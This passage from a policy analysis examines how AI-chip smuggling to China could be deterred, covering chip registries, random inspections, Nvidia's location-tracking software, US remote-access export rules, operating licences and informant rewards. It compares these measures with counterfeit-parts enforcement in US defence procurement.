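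*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Fist and Grunewald, CNAS, 2023) has the narrower aim of enforcing US export controls. It proposes that BIS create the registry by attaching a reporting duty to export licences, which BIS would normally grant. Every two weeks, BIS would pick chip IDs at random and tell the owners to post those chips to one of about 30 US commercial offices around the world. Staff there would check the ID, look for tampering, examine the package receipt to see where the chip had come from, and return the chip within a day or two. The deadline for posting a chip would be too short for its owner to bring it back from China unnoticed.

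The number of checks depends on how much smuggling the inspector wants to be sure of catching. If *N* of the *S* chips in the registry are missing, one random check misses them all with probability 1 − *N*/*S*. To have a probability *P* of finding at least one, the inspector needs

ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

checks. With a million chips, 10,000 of them missing, and *P* at 90%, the answer is about 229. Repeating this every six months would take some 460 checks a year, and Fist and Grunewald estimated a total cost of about $11 million a year, most of it for staff. They also expected little disruption, because data centres already swap out 10 to 100 times as many chips when hardware fails.

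The formula assumes that every missing chip fails its check. If holders could pass off a substitute half the time, the inspector would need about 460 checks every six months instead of 229.

Under the CNAS plan, owners are supposed to report sales and losses truthfully and mail in a chip when told to, but Fist and Grunewald do not assume that all of them will. If a chip fails to arrive, BIS can investigate its current and previous owners, visit the premises, or block further purchases for a time. A refusal therefore gives BIS a reason to act, provided that someone within reach of US law is still responsible for the chip.

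Scher and Thiergart cite both proposals in their survey, which describes a scheme where chip owners and data-centre operators would register every AI chip and its location with a central regulator. They rate its feasibility as "High", meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle, and estimate that it would take less than a year to design and implement. That estimate assumes political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. The rating is best read as a judgement that keeping such a list is technically easy.

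Here the cooperation has to come from governments, which would keep the registry up to date and admit the inspectors described earlier. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not withstand a determined adversary, and older chips would be missing from the registry until somebody found and added them.

### Willing holders

A purchaser who suspects a fake wants an accurate check, and many holders of AI chips may want one too. Shavit observes that data-centre operators buy most of these chips, and he considers these operators well suited to reporting transfers and accepting occasional inspections. Cloud companies also have a commercial use for attestation, because a customer who trains a valuable model on rented chips wants proof that its data have stayed on them and that nobody has tampered with the model. Nvidia already sees enough demand to offer Fleet Intelligence, a service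 that lets customers monitor their own chips.

A bank that accepts chips as security for a loan wants to know that they exist and that the borrower has not pledged them to a second bank. An insurer wants to know that the chips in a claim were on the premises when it issued the policy. Theft victims most resemble the purchaser in the counterfeit rules, because they have lost something and gain by reporting it. Cankaya quotes the engineering association IEEE-USA, which compares chip IDs to the serial numbers on banknotes because a buyer can check the IDs in a shipment against a list of stolen ones. The defence industry's shared database of suspect parts works much the same way.

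This argument rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Shavit describes what operators could do and might gain, but he did not survey them, and lenders' and insurers' interest is inferred from the incentives in their contracts. The chip industry's opposition to the Chip Security Act also suggests that some firms would accept proving to a customer or a bank that a chip is genuine but resist telling a foreign government where it is.

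If the willing majority does exist, the inspector has a shorter list of unexplained chips to check. Suppose 10,000 of the same million chips are diverted, and honest holders prove where 950,000 of the others are. The remaining 50,000 include all the diverted chips, so one in five chips on the list is diverted, up from one in a hundred. By Fist and Grunewald's formula, 11 checks of the shorter list give the same confidence as 229 checks of the full one.

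However, a diverter can pretend to be a willing holder. If the broker in the Malaysian case had registered his chips at the address he showed to inspectors, they would be among the 950,000 explained chips, and checks of the shorter list would find none of them. A diverter could also report his chips stolen to cover up the diversion.

Inspectors can limit the damage if they never exempt anyone completely. The CNAS plan would check trusted cloud companies less often and riskier buyers more often, and a registered chip that had gone to China could still be picked at random for inspection. Shavit would investigate any owner who lost a large number of chips. Both would leave out some small purchases, and Fist and Grunewald suggest the cutoff could be orders of eight chips or fewer. They accept this only while that part of the market stays small, since smugglers could otherwise split their orders.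 A cooperative majority therefore saves inspectors work only if its members also accept some checks.

### What a smuggler's customer wants to know

A Chinese developer who buys smuggled AI chips is a complicit buyer, one who knows the goods are illicit and wants them anyway. But he still doesn't want to pay $50,000 for a dud, so he has the same interest as a defence contractor in getting a genuine chip.

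Fake graphics cards are common enough to worry him, though the well-documented cases involve consumer models. Thubron's *Repair shop discovers near-perfect fake RTX 4090 with laser-etched VRAM* describes a card sent to a US repair shop because computers could not detect it. Someone had remarked its chips, as in the counterfeit military parts described earlier, by shaving down the memory chips and etching new markings on them, and by polishing and relabelling the main processor. The technician missed the fraud until examining the card under a microscope. Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU*, which appears to report on the same card, identifies the processor as a cheaper Nvidia model.

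Other fakes are cruder. According to TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies*, a Chinese hardware dealer paid about $221 for a second-hand card whose processor was a piece of plastic. Its date code suggested it was made in 2030. Tom's Hardware's *German scammer dupes two different buyers into spending thousands* reports the sale of two RTX 5090 cards with no processor or memory inside, for €1,800 and €2,250. The seller provided plausible invoices. One buyer met him in person but had no computer with him to test the card. He later found that the serial numbers on the card and the box did not match.

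Confirmed fakes of data-centre chips are much harder to find. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the owner of two second-hand H100s asks whether they are counterfeit or refurbished. The cards showed a hardware code for a different version of the H100, and each had an unfamiliar warranty sticker over a screw. The thread does not settle that question. Altered chips do circulate. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found repair shops in China that salvage components from dead boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. Whether such a product is counterfeit depends on what the seller tells the buyer.

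The reply in the forum thread says buyers can check an H100 themselves by putting it in a secure mode on a server with a compatible processor and running Nvidia's attestation software. A pass means the chip is very probably a real H100. A genuine chip moved from one type of board to another would also pass, so the check doesn't verify everything around the chip.

Nothing in that procedure requires the buyer to tell an export-control officer where the chip is. Authenticity and authorised location are separate facts, and the parties care about them differently:

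| | The chip is where the registry lists it | The chip is somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine chip** | The honest holder and the inspector are both satisfied | The smuggler's customer is satisfied; the inspector is not |
| **Fake or altered chip** | An honest buyer has a bad purchase, or an inspector is looking at a dummy | The smuggler's customer has a bad purchase |

Counterfeit rules are meant to find the chips in the bottom row, while a tracking scheme such as the one in the Chip Security Act is mainly meant to find those in the top right cell.

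The smuggler's customer will therefore check the first fact privately and conceal the second. Good authentication may even help the smuggler. In the case described earlier, about 2,000 chips had a resale price of $103 million. If buyers feared that one chip in ten was fake and could not test them, they might pay about $10 million less, cutting the smuggler's gross margin by roughly a fifth. A reliable test would remove that fear and restore the margin.

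However, the customer's insistence on genuine chips also preserves evidence. A chip that can pass attestation still has its secret key and usually its factory ID. A buyer who hopes to resell it has a reason to leave both intact, because the next buyer will want to run the same test. If the chip is later seized, stolen or sold to someone willing to talk to investigators, they can use its ID and the production record to trace it to the last registered owner, much as researchers traced the chips in captured Russian hardware.

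## The view that cooperation can be made a condition of supply and use

A holder who would rather hide his chips may still cooperate if he would otherwise lose something he needs, such as next year's chips, repairs, a good resale price or permission to keep running his hardware. On this view, a tracking scheme can work even if holders do not share the inspector's interest, as long as somebody can withhold one of these things from a holder who refuses a check.

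The counterfeit rules already make cooperation partly a condition of supply. A contractor without an acceptable detection system can lose payments and the government's approval of its purchasing system, so even a careless firm has a reason to test its parts. The parallel with AI chips is an inference, since the people who propose conditions on chips base their arguments on export control, not on the counterfeit rules.

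Jensen Huang appealed to the same motive in May 2025, when he still denied that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips. He argued that buyers monitored themselves because they wanted to keep buying, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

Refusing to supply a customer is easier than fining him. To fine him for diversion, the government has to prove it happened and find assets to collect from, while a supplier can refuse the next order simply because the customer would not answer a question. But the threat of refusal won't deter a customer who never meant to order again.

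### Future supply

Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as optional software, calling it "Opt-In" in its own headline. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* says the company officially presented it to large cloud firms as a way to manage their machines. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, says customers can use it to see all their GPUs around the world, monitor the health of the systems they run in, and verify cryptographically that nobody has tampered with the GPUs. The tool is free, and anyone can read its code.

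The cryptographic check is a form of attestation, so it needs a chip that can produce its own signatures, as the H100 can. Nvidia planned to launch the location check first on Blackwell, the next generation, which has stronger attestation features. Many of the chips smuggled before 2025 are from older generations.

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first session with Congress, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs for AI) outside the United States. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS uses the tool's records of each chip's identity and location in its audits. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

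The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a small part of what Nvidia has sold, and a single very large data centre can hold as many. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose. The strength of the condition depends on whether a neocloud that removes the software would lose its next order or only get a reminder.

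Some firms are willing to cooperate in exchange for supply. Martin spoke to Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm that sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia. Rudometkin said the company would certainly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped get its customers approved for GPUs. He had no particular wish to be monitored, but his company wanted the chips, and this view depends only on that motive.

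Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under US criminal investigation over alleged smuggling, is a harder test of this view. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports Huang's account of the case to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Nvidia had looked into its shipments to Megaspeed, which often sat in boxes for weeks or months before installation. Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes, and its general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

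As this view recommends, Nvidia withheld future chips from Megaspeed because it had obstructed an inspection, without waiting for proof of diversion. But the cutoff may not have stopped Megaspeed from getting chips. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says Nvidia dates the cutoff to June 2025. Malaysian trade records reportedly show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. If the date and the records are both right, Megaspeed probably got the processors through another seller, such as a server maker or a reseller.

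Huang described the same weakness to the senators when he said that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia can threaten its direct customers, but it doesn't sell to their customers. The counterfeit rules address a similar problem by making contractors pass their duties down to subcontractors. A chip supplier could do the same by requiring every reseller to refuse anyone on the no-sale list. Nvidia has some influence further down the chain. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* says Nvidia reportedly told the manufacturers that build servers around its chips to halt shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

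Someone also has to want to enforce the condition, and Nvidia loses revenue whenever it refuses a sale. Freedom Bunker relays a Semafor report about January negotiations over the terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Officials wanted sellers to find out who their cloud customers were and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Teter reportedly called the demand to identify cloud customers a deal-killer, and Nvidia pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. BIS said agencies routinely work with companies on licence conditions.

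### The Commerce Department's conditions

A government can impose conditions on every supplier at once. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule on remote access to advanced chips, and the rule took effect three days later. Its two main parts cover who uses the chips and where they go.

The first part applies to data centres anywhere in the world. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure BIS uses to compare chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750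 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between buildings.

The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for buyers with US headquarters or a US parent, as long as the seller reports the transaction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless every party is on a pre-approved list.

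Under the first part, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. A data centre that refuses to answer may therefore not get the chips, even if nobody has shown that it did anything wrong. The counterfeit rules treat suspect parts similarly, since reasonable doubt about a part is enough to trigger a contractor's duties.

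The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. An operator that starts renting computing power to a covered company above the threshold needs authorisation, even if the original export was lawful. Operators who were already doing this when the rule took effect have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they face restrictions on future exports. The government can block new shipments of servers to Johor, in southern Malaysia, even though it cannot easily seize those already there.

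All this burdens honest buyers too. Rudometkin told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region".

The December hearings added political pressure but no new conditions on buyers. Teter testified to two House committees on 2 December, and KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that lawmakers came away doubting how rigorously Nvidia complied with the law. According to The Korea Times, Teter told them he was not in charge of export compliance, although the lawmakers said Huang had portrayed him as responsible for it. Members of both parties wanted to pass chip legislation before the end of the year. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat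 on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, planned more public hearings once his party took control in January.

### Support and resale

A holder who never buys another chip may still need help with the ones he has. Nvidia says it gives diverted products no service, support or updates. If that makes a smuggled chip much less useful, a buyer should pay less for it and the smuggler should earn less.

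The evidence suggests that buyers can manage without Nvidia's support. The Chinese repair shops that GamersNexus found provide an alternative to the manufacturer's warranty. Nvidia also publishes its main drivers on its website, where a holder can download them without proving how he got the chip. And in the case described earlier, about 2,000 chips had a resale price roughly double the manufacturer's, so someone expected buyers to pay that premium for hardware without official support.

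The newest systems may be harder to run without outside support, because they combine many chips in one rack with shared cooling and networking, but diverted ones are still turning up. Bloomberg found Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, confirmed that the servers had originally gone to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. This shows that the servers arrived, but not how well they run or who repairs them. Little public evidence exists on how diverted systems perform over several years, and a shortage of spare parts would take time to show.

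Nvidia could give holders a stronger reason to cooperate by requiring a registered chip ID before it released an update or accepted a repair. Each repair would then also be an inspection, since the holder would be sending in the chip voluntarily. Data centres replace failed chips far more often than they would be asked for random ones under the CNAS plan, so this could produce many checks at low cost. A diverter would avoid inspection by using an independent repair shop, but he would have to do so for every repair.

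Resale offers a similar opportunity. A title record, like the document that comes with a used car, would show who had owned a chip and whether each transfer was authorised. The owner of the two second-hand H100s with unfamiliar warranty stickers could have checked this record instead of having to ask about them on a forum. If most buyers demanded a clean record, a holder who broke it would lose money when reselling the chip.

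How much a holder would lose by not registering transfers depends on the gap between a chip's price with a clean title and its price without one. Suppose a three-year-old chip sells for $10,000 with a clean title and $7,000 without. The $3,000 difference might persuade an honest but disorganised firm to register its transfers. It would not stop a smuggler who can make $10,000 or more on the same chip today, especially if his customer in China doesn't plan to resell it where buyers ask for the title.

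### Permission to operate

A diverted chip keeps working under supply and support conditions, but an operating licence would make it stop after a set time unless its holder renewed the licence. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025), the Chip Security Act's co-sponsor, proposes renewals every six months. The chip would not need to stay online. Each time it started up, it would check its licence against a trusted internal clock and would not run if the licence had expired. Foster says Nvidia's GPU modules already contain such a clock.

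An embedded off-switch would build the check into the chip's own circuits. It could work like this:

1. The chip generates a fresh random number and gives it to the holder.
2. The holder sends the number to the licensing authority, along with the chip's ID and whatever evidence the authority requires, such as a location check.
3. If satisfied, the authority signs the number together with an allowance, for example six months of running time, and sends the result back as a licence.
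4. A circuit on the chip uses the authority's public key to verify the signature, and confirms that the number is the one it generated.
5. The chip adds the allowance to a counter and discards the number. The counter runs down as the chip works, and at zero the circuit blocks further computation until a new licence arrives.

This reverses the roles in attestation, where the chip signs the inspector's number. The fresh number stops the holder from reusing last year's licence or copying a licence from another chip. The authority also doesn't need to find a missing chip to stop it, because the chip stops by default.

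Unlike a fine, a licence of this kind deters smugglers by reducing what they gain from diverting a chip. Suppose a chip is worth $50,000 and would be equally useful in each month of a five-year life. A month's use is then worth about $833. If a smuggler diverts the chip just after a six-month renewal, his customer gets at most $5,000 worth of computing. If he diverts it at a random point between renewals, the average is $2,500. No informed customer would pay the full price for that, even if the authorities never identified him.

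Those figures assume that the lock holds, and Foster identifies several ways around it. He says Nvidia's public documents are ambiguous about whether a debugging mode lets someone bypass the secure start-up process. Exported chips would have to ship without such a mode. They would also need "rollback protection", which stops a holder from reinstalling older software with a weaker check. Foster's version checks the licence only at start-up, so a chip can keep running until somebody restarts it. The counter in the embedded design closes that gap, but it has to be built into the circuitry during manufacture, so it would not affect existing chips.

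Foster has wanted such a licence from the beginning. Reuters reported that his original plan would have directed regulators to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. The bill he and his colleagues introduced in May 2025 called only for a study of the idea. According to Infobae, he now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors, with each chip verifying its licence before it connects.

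### Rewards for information

Under the counterfeit rules, the purchaser discovers the fraud and reports it. A diverter won't report himself, but he can't move thousands of servers alone. Freight agents, warehouse staff, technicians and accountants see parts of the operation, and most of them earn a small share of the profit. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced by two US senators in 2025, would have BIS pay informants a share of the fines it collects.

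Suppose a scheme needs 20 people and each of them has a 3% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. If a reward doubles each person's chance to 6%, that rises to about 71%. Real accomplices don't decide independently, since a careful smuggler hires relatives and tells most of his workers very little. But he still has to bear the cost of keeping everyone quiet, while the government pays only the informant whose tip leads to a fine.

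The broker in the earlier example expected to gain $40 million and faced a $100 million penalty. A reward of 10% of the penalty would be $10 million. If each of his 20 helpers thought a tip had a one-in-ten chance of leading to payment, tipping would be worth $1 million on average to each of them. Matching that for all 20 would cost the broker $20 million, half his expected gain.

A share of a fine is worth nothing if the government can't collect it, as may happen with a shell company. A fixed reward from public funds would avoid this problem, though BIS would need a larger budget. Rewards also attract false tips, including from competitors. The counterfeit rules protect a contractor from liability if it made a reasonable effort to check its facts, and an informant programme could require a similar effort. The programme would reach fewer people inside China, where selling the chips is legal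 and an informant who helped the US government might be in danger.

### Backdoors, other suppliers and the power to disable

Nvidia has objected most strongly to conditions that could let someone switch a chip off. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in and create other vulnerabilities. When it introduced Fleet Intelligence four months later, it said the service had no kill switch, Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*.

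The word "backdoor" covers several risks. A secret way into a chip would let an intruder read a customer's data or take control of the machine. A tool that reports a chip's identity and location doesn't need that access, and outsiders can inspect Fleet Intelligence's open-source code to see what it collects. An operating licence doesn't have to be secret either, and the circuit that checks it doesn't have to be able to read the customer's work. Nvidia's remark that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor therefore leaves open whether a publicly known lock is acceptable.

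Even a publicly known lock can fail. A thief who stole the authority's signing key could license smuggled chips, and an attacker who blocked renewals could eventually shut down an honest data centre, perhaps a hospital's or a bank's. Longer licences give operators more time to fix a failed renewal, but they also give a smuggler's customer more use of the chip. In the earlier example, a one-month licence would cut the customer's maximum benefit from $5,000 to $833 and give honest operators at most a month to recover from an outage at the licensing authority.

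In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Chinese officials have also warned the company against tracking features, according to Vietnam Star. Nvidia may therefore lose customers in China if it adds a feature that reassures Washington. The Standard reports that Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres is already close to zero, so the immediate loss would be small.

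That figure also limits what a supplier can threaten. A Chinese developer who buys almost nothing from Nvidia legally has little future supply to lose. The threat of losing supply works better on firms in Malaysia or Singapore that want to stay in business, and on Chinese companies that rent computing power from them. It works least well on a shell company set up for one purchase. An operating licence would affect all of them, so the argument over locks matters more than the one over reporting tools.

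CSIS has warned that buyers might go elsewhere if chips come with conditions. For now they have few good alternatives, because Nvidia and AMD dominate the market for high-end AI chips. If only Nvidia imposed conditions, customers could turn to AMD, but a rule binding both companies would leave them with weaker chips from suppliers such as Huawei. Strict conditions still give foreign governments and cloud companies a reason to pay for alternatives, so Washington may lose its leverage sooner if it uses it often. Nvidia evidently takes the commercial risk seriously, saying in July 2026 that the proposal to regulate remote access could have "a material impact on our business".

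The last objection is that whoever controls the licences could abuse them. A government might refuse to renew the licences for an ally's chips during a trade dispute, or cut off a company it disliked. The draft of the Chip Security Act that CSIS examined prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and puts off stronger enforcement measures until after a study.

Foster expects other countries to reject a system in which a US president alone decides who may run AI chips. He would split the signing key among the countries that control essential parts of the chip supply chain. In his example, six countries each hold a share and any four can issue a licence together. No single government could then license a chip or block a renewal, but any three could block a renewal by refusing to sign. The system would survive if one of the six fell to an invader. Foster's examples of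 countries with a place in the supply chain include the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not Malaysia, where many of the chips needing licence renewals would be. He mentions Malaysia as a place where even companies that seem trustworthy may need a closer look.

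## Whether buyers of ordinary parts share the inspector's interest

The three views differ on AI chip holders, but all are based on the assumption that buyers of ordinary parts want genuine ones. If these buyers are often careless or knowingly buy fakes, anti-counterfeiting rules already deal with uncooperative buyers, and the two problems are more similar than they seem. US defence supply is a good place to check this assumption, because its customers have more reason than most to fear fakes.

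### The buyers of one ejection seat

Several parties count as "the buyer" of a memory chip in an ejection seat. A purchasing agent at an electronics firm finds the chip, and probably gets more credit for a low price and quick delivery than for asking awkward questions. The firm may have to pay for a replacement if the chip is fake. The government pays for the aircraft, and the pilot relies on the seat but never sees the chip.

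The purchasing agent's incentives can differ sharply from the pilot's. *2024 Numbers Crunch* describes purchasing staff who turn to riskier online sources when they face shortages and pressure from customers. Smith, who wrote it, works for ERAI, which keeps a database of suspect parts for paying members.

The death of Lieutenant Schmitz, whose F-16 seat contained at least ten suspect parts, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a part was genuine. Air Force Times' *An F-16 pilot died when his ejection seat failed. Was it counterfeit?* (2022) reports that the Air Force laboratory, in slides from August 2020, called the parts "strictly" suspect and was not sure whether any of them had made the seat fail. The laboratory said greater confidence would require destructive tests, and it is unclear whether anyone did them.

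The accident board's findings suggest another possible cause. According to *Air Force Knew It Had Ejection Seat Problem, Didn't Speed Fix* (2021), two of the three control channels in the seat's sequencer failed, one because of an error at power-on and the other because of signal noise. The Air Force had seen the problem in about 9% of live ejections and sled tests, so it could have occurred without fake parts.

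The Air Force had also put off repairs, which shows that an organisation can want working equipment and still tolerate a known defect. Air Force Times reports that the service's safety centre recommended replacing the sequencer with more reliable hardware in 2012, and that Schmitz's seat had gone three years without a repair because spares were short.

His widow, Valerie Schmitz, sued Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, and the companies behind the seat and the sequencer. Her *Amended Complaint* (2022) alleges that they knew, or should have known, that the sequencers contained counterfeit parts. It also alleges that Teledyne, the sequencer's maker, destroyed evidence by removing and replacing five chips before the laboratory received the circuit board. According to the complaint, the unit had gone to Teledyne for analysis and a download of its memory, which might be an innocent reason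 to remove some of the chips. Either way, Teledyne had a stake in the result and had the board before the independent inspector did.

In February 2023 the *Joint Request for Tangible and Documentary Evidence* (2023) still described the cause of the crash and responsibility for it as disputed. A separate Air Force investigation into procurement fraud began in January 2021 and was still open in September 2022, according to Defense News' *Air Force discloses procurement fraud probe, provides few details* (2022). The Air Force would not say what the investigation covered.

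A later case concerns the same kind of sequencer. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* of December 2025, Teledyne's ejection-seat business agreed to pay $1,528,832 to settle claims about 216 sequencers delivered to the Navy in 2011 and 2012. The original manufacturer had stopped making one of the sequencers' memory chips. The government alleges that Teledyne bought some of these chips from an unauthorised broker, that the chips did not meet the approved specification, and that Teledyne knowingly caused false claims for payment. Teledyne denies this, and the Justice Department's *Teledyne Electronic Safety Products Agrees to Pay $1.5M* says liability has not been determined.

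The settlement does not describe the chips as counterfeit or make any finding about the F-16 seat. Its list of serial numbers starts at 4742, above the 2538 that the complaint gives for the sequencer in the accident. If the allegations are true, though, a firm solved its own supply problem in a way that added to a pilot's risk. The settlement cost the firm about $7,100 per sequencer.

The pilot has the strongest interest in a genuine part, but he has the least control over whether he gets one and cannot test the chip. The Feres doctrine also bars him from suing the military for most injuries suffered in service, which is why the lawsuit names only companies.

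### What investigators found

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) investigated counterfeit parts in defence equipment for about a year in 2011 and 2012. It gathered roughly 1,800 suspect cases from 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts, and traced well over 100 of the cases through the supply chain. More than 70% of the parts it traced came from China. Because the cases were not a random sample, they can't show what share of all defence parts was fake, but they do show what firms did when they had reason to be suspicious.

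Mostly, they told nobody in authority. The committee concluded that the vast majority of the cases had gone unreported to DoD or to criminal investigators. Boeing did not tell the Navy about a suspect part in its P-8A aircraft until the committee began asking. L-3 Communications told the Air Force about suspect memory chips in the C-27J the day before committee staff were due to meet the officials responsible for that aircraft. GIDEP, the shared database for such warnings, received only 271 reports in those two years. (One report can cover several parts or cases, so the two totals are not directly comparable.)

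L-3's purchase also shows how little some buyers checked. The supplier in China chose 18 chips and sent them to L-3's distributor for testing. They passed, and the supplier then sold the company more than ten thousand. L-3's process at the time required no further independent tests. L-3 was entitled to pick its own sample but let the seller choose it, which gave the seller an advantage that a diverter has to stage an inspection to get.

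The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried buying parts itself. For GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), investigators invented a company, complete with an owner, employees and a website, and applied to three online trading platforms for electronic parts. Two accepted it, and none contacted its references. The investigators then bought 16 parts, usually from the cheapest vendor that gave enough information to complete the purchase:

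- Seven had genuine part numbers for obsolete or rare components. An independent laboratory judged all seven suspect counterfeit.
- Five had genuine part numbers but date codes later than the last date of manufacture. The laboratory judged these suspect too.
- Four had part numbers that GAO knew did not exist. Vendors supplied them anyway.

Vendors in China filled all 16 orders. GAO warned that its sample could not show how common counterfeiting was, and the method was bound to attract bad sellers, since an honest one could not have filled nine of the 16 orders. The purchases show that a purchasing agent who sorts by price and accepts what arrives can easily buy many counterfeits, but they are weaker evidence of how many real buyers are that careless.

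Contractors may not know where their parts came from. In one of the Senate cases, parts for a Navy helicopter changed hands five times before they reached the Raytheon subcontractor that used them. Das (2026) concludes in *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* that any firm in the supply chain may pass on unauthorised parts, so each customer has to protect itself.

### Making the contractor pay

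The earlier model, in which a purchaser tests a part when *p* × *L* > *c*, assumed that the purchaser bore the whole loss. If it bears only a share *s*, it tests when

*s* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

The earlier figures were a 2% chance of a fake, a $50,000 loss and a $200 test. The expected loss is therefore $1,000, and the purchaser tests only if it bears more than a fifth of that. A firm that can pass 90% of the loss to its customer would spend $200 to save $100, so it skips the test, even though it is honest and may prefer genuine parts.

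Until 2012, defence contractors could often charge the government for the cost of dealing with counterfeit parts. The Senate committee objected that contractors had little reason to look harder for fakes if they could recover the cost of their own failure to detect them. It pointed out that some contractors did not cover such costs for their own suppliers. Raytheon's standard terms made the seller pay for repairing and replacing defective parts, and BAE's terms were similar.

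At the end of 2011, Congress changed the rule by passing a defence authorisation act that barred the larger contractors it covered from recovering the cost of counterfeit parts, and of the rework needed to remove them, under DoD contracts. In the model, this raises *s*, but not all the way to 1, because the cost of rework is only part of the loss. A faulty chip can also cause a pilot's death, and the contractor doesn't bear that loss by replacing the chip, though a lawsuit may make it pay something.

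Higher liability can also backfire. A contractor that discovers a fake part before installing it can reject the part and blame the supplier. But a contractor that discovers the fake after delivering 200 systems that contain it may face a large bill, so, like a diverter, it may benefit from hiding what it knows.

The rules partly allow for this. According to GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016), a contractor could still recover its costs if it had an approved detection system, the government had supplied the parts, and it gave notice within 60 days of learning of the problem. This exception rewards prompt disclosure, but it is narrow. As GAO described it, it did not cover parts the contractor had bought itself. The Justice Department can also reward disclosure, as it did when it gave Teledyne credit for cooperating with its investigation, including by sharing updates through GIDEP.

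### Why firms keep quiet

Reporting a fake is harder to encourage than testing for one, because most of the benefit goes to other firms. Suppose a report would save ten other buyers $20,000 each, or $200,000 in total, but would not benefit the firm that files it. Filing costs that firm $5,000 in staff time and carries a 1% chance of a $2 million lawsuit from the supplier, for an expected cost of $25,000. Protection from lawsuits would cut the cost to $5,000, but the firm would still have no financial reason to report unless it expected a benefit in return or a penalty for silence.

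The 2012 act combined protection from such lawsuits with a duty, for the contractors it covered, to report suspect parts within 60 days.

GAO checked the results in 2016 by analysing five years of GIDEP reports, comparing them with other databases, and interviewing officials and seven large contractors. It found 526 reports of suspect counterfeits for the fiscal years 2011 to 2015:

| Who reported | Reports | Concentration |
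|---|---|---|
| Independent distributors | 207 | Three companies filed 103 |
| Original equipment manufacturers | 178 | Two companies filed 122 |
| Government agencies | 43 | The Navy filed more than half of DoD's 40 |
| Others | 98 | |

Five companies filed more than 40% of the reports of suspected counterfeit parts. The Army and the Air Force filed none and said they relied on their contractors to file them. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies about 90% of the military's repair parts, filed nine. It usually waited to report a part until a criminal investigation had confirmed it was counterfeit, which could take five to seven years. One of its officials told GAO that he knew the policy required him to report suspect parts but disagreed with it.

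GAO also looked at 268 parts that DoD staff had labelled suspect counterfeit in a separate quality database, and could clearly match only ten to a GIDEP report. Some of the other suspicions were probably wrong, but defence officials agreed that at least some of those parts should have been in GIDEP. These agencies had no profit to protect, so money can't be the only reason purchasers don't report suspect parts, and caution and habit can also stop them.

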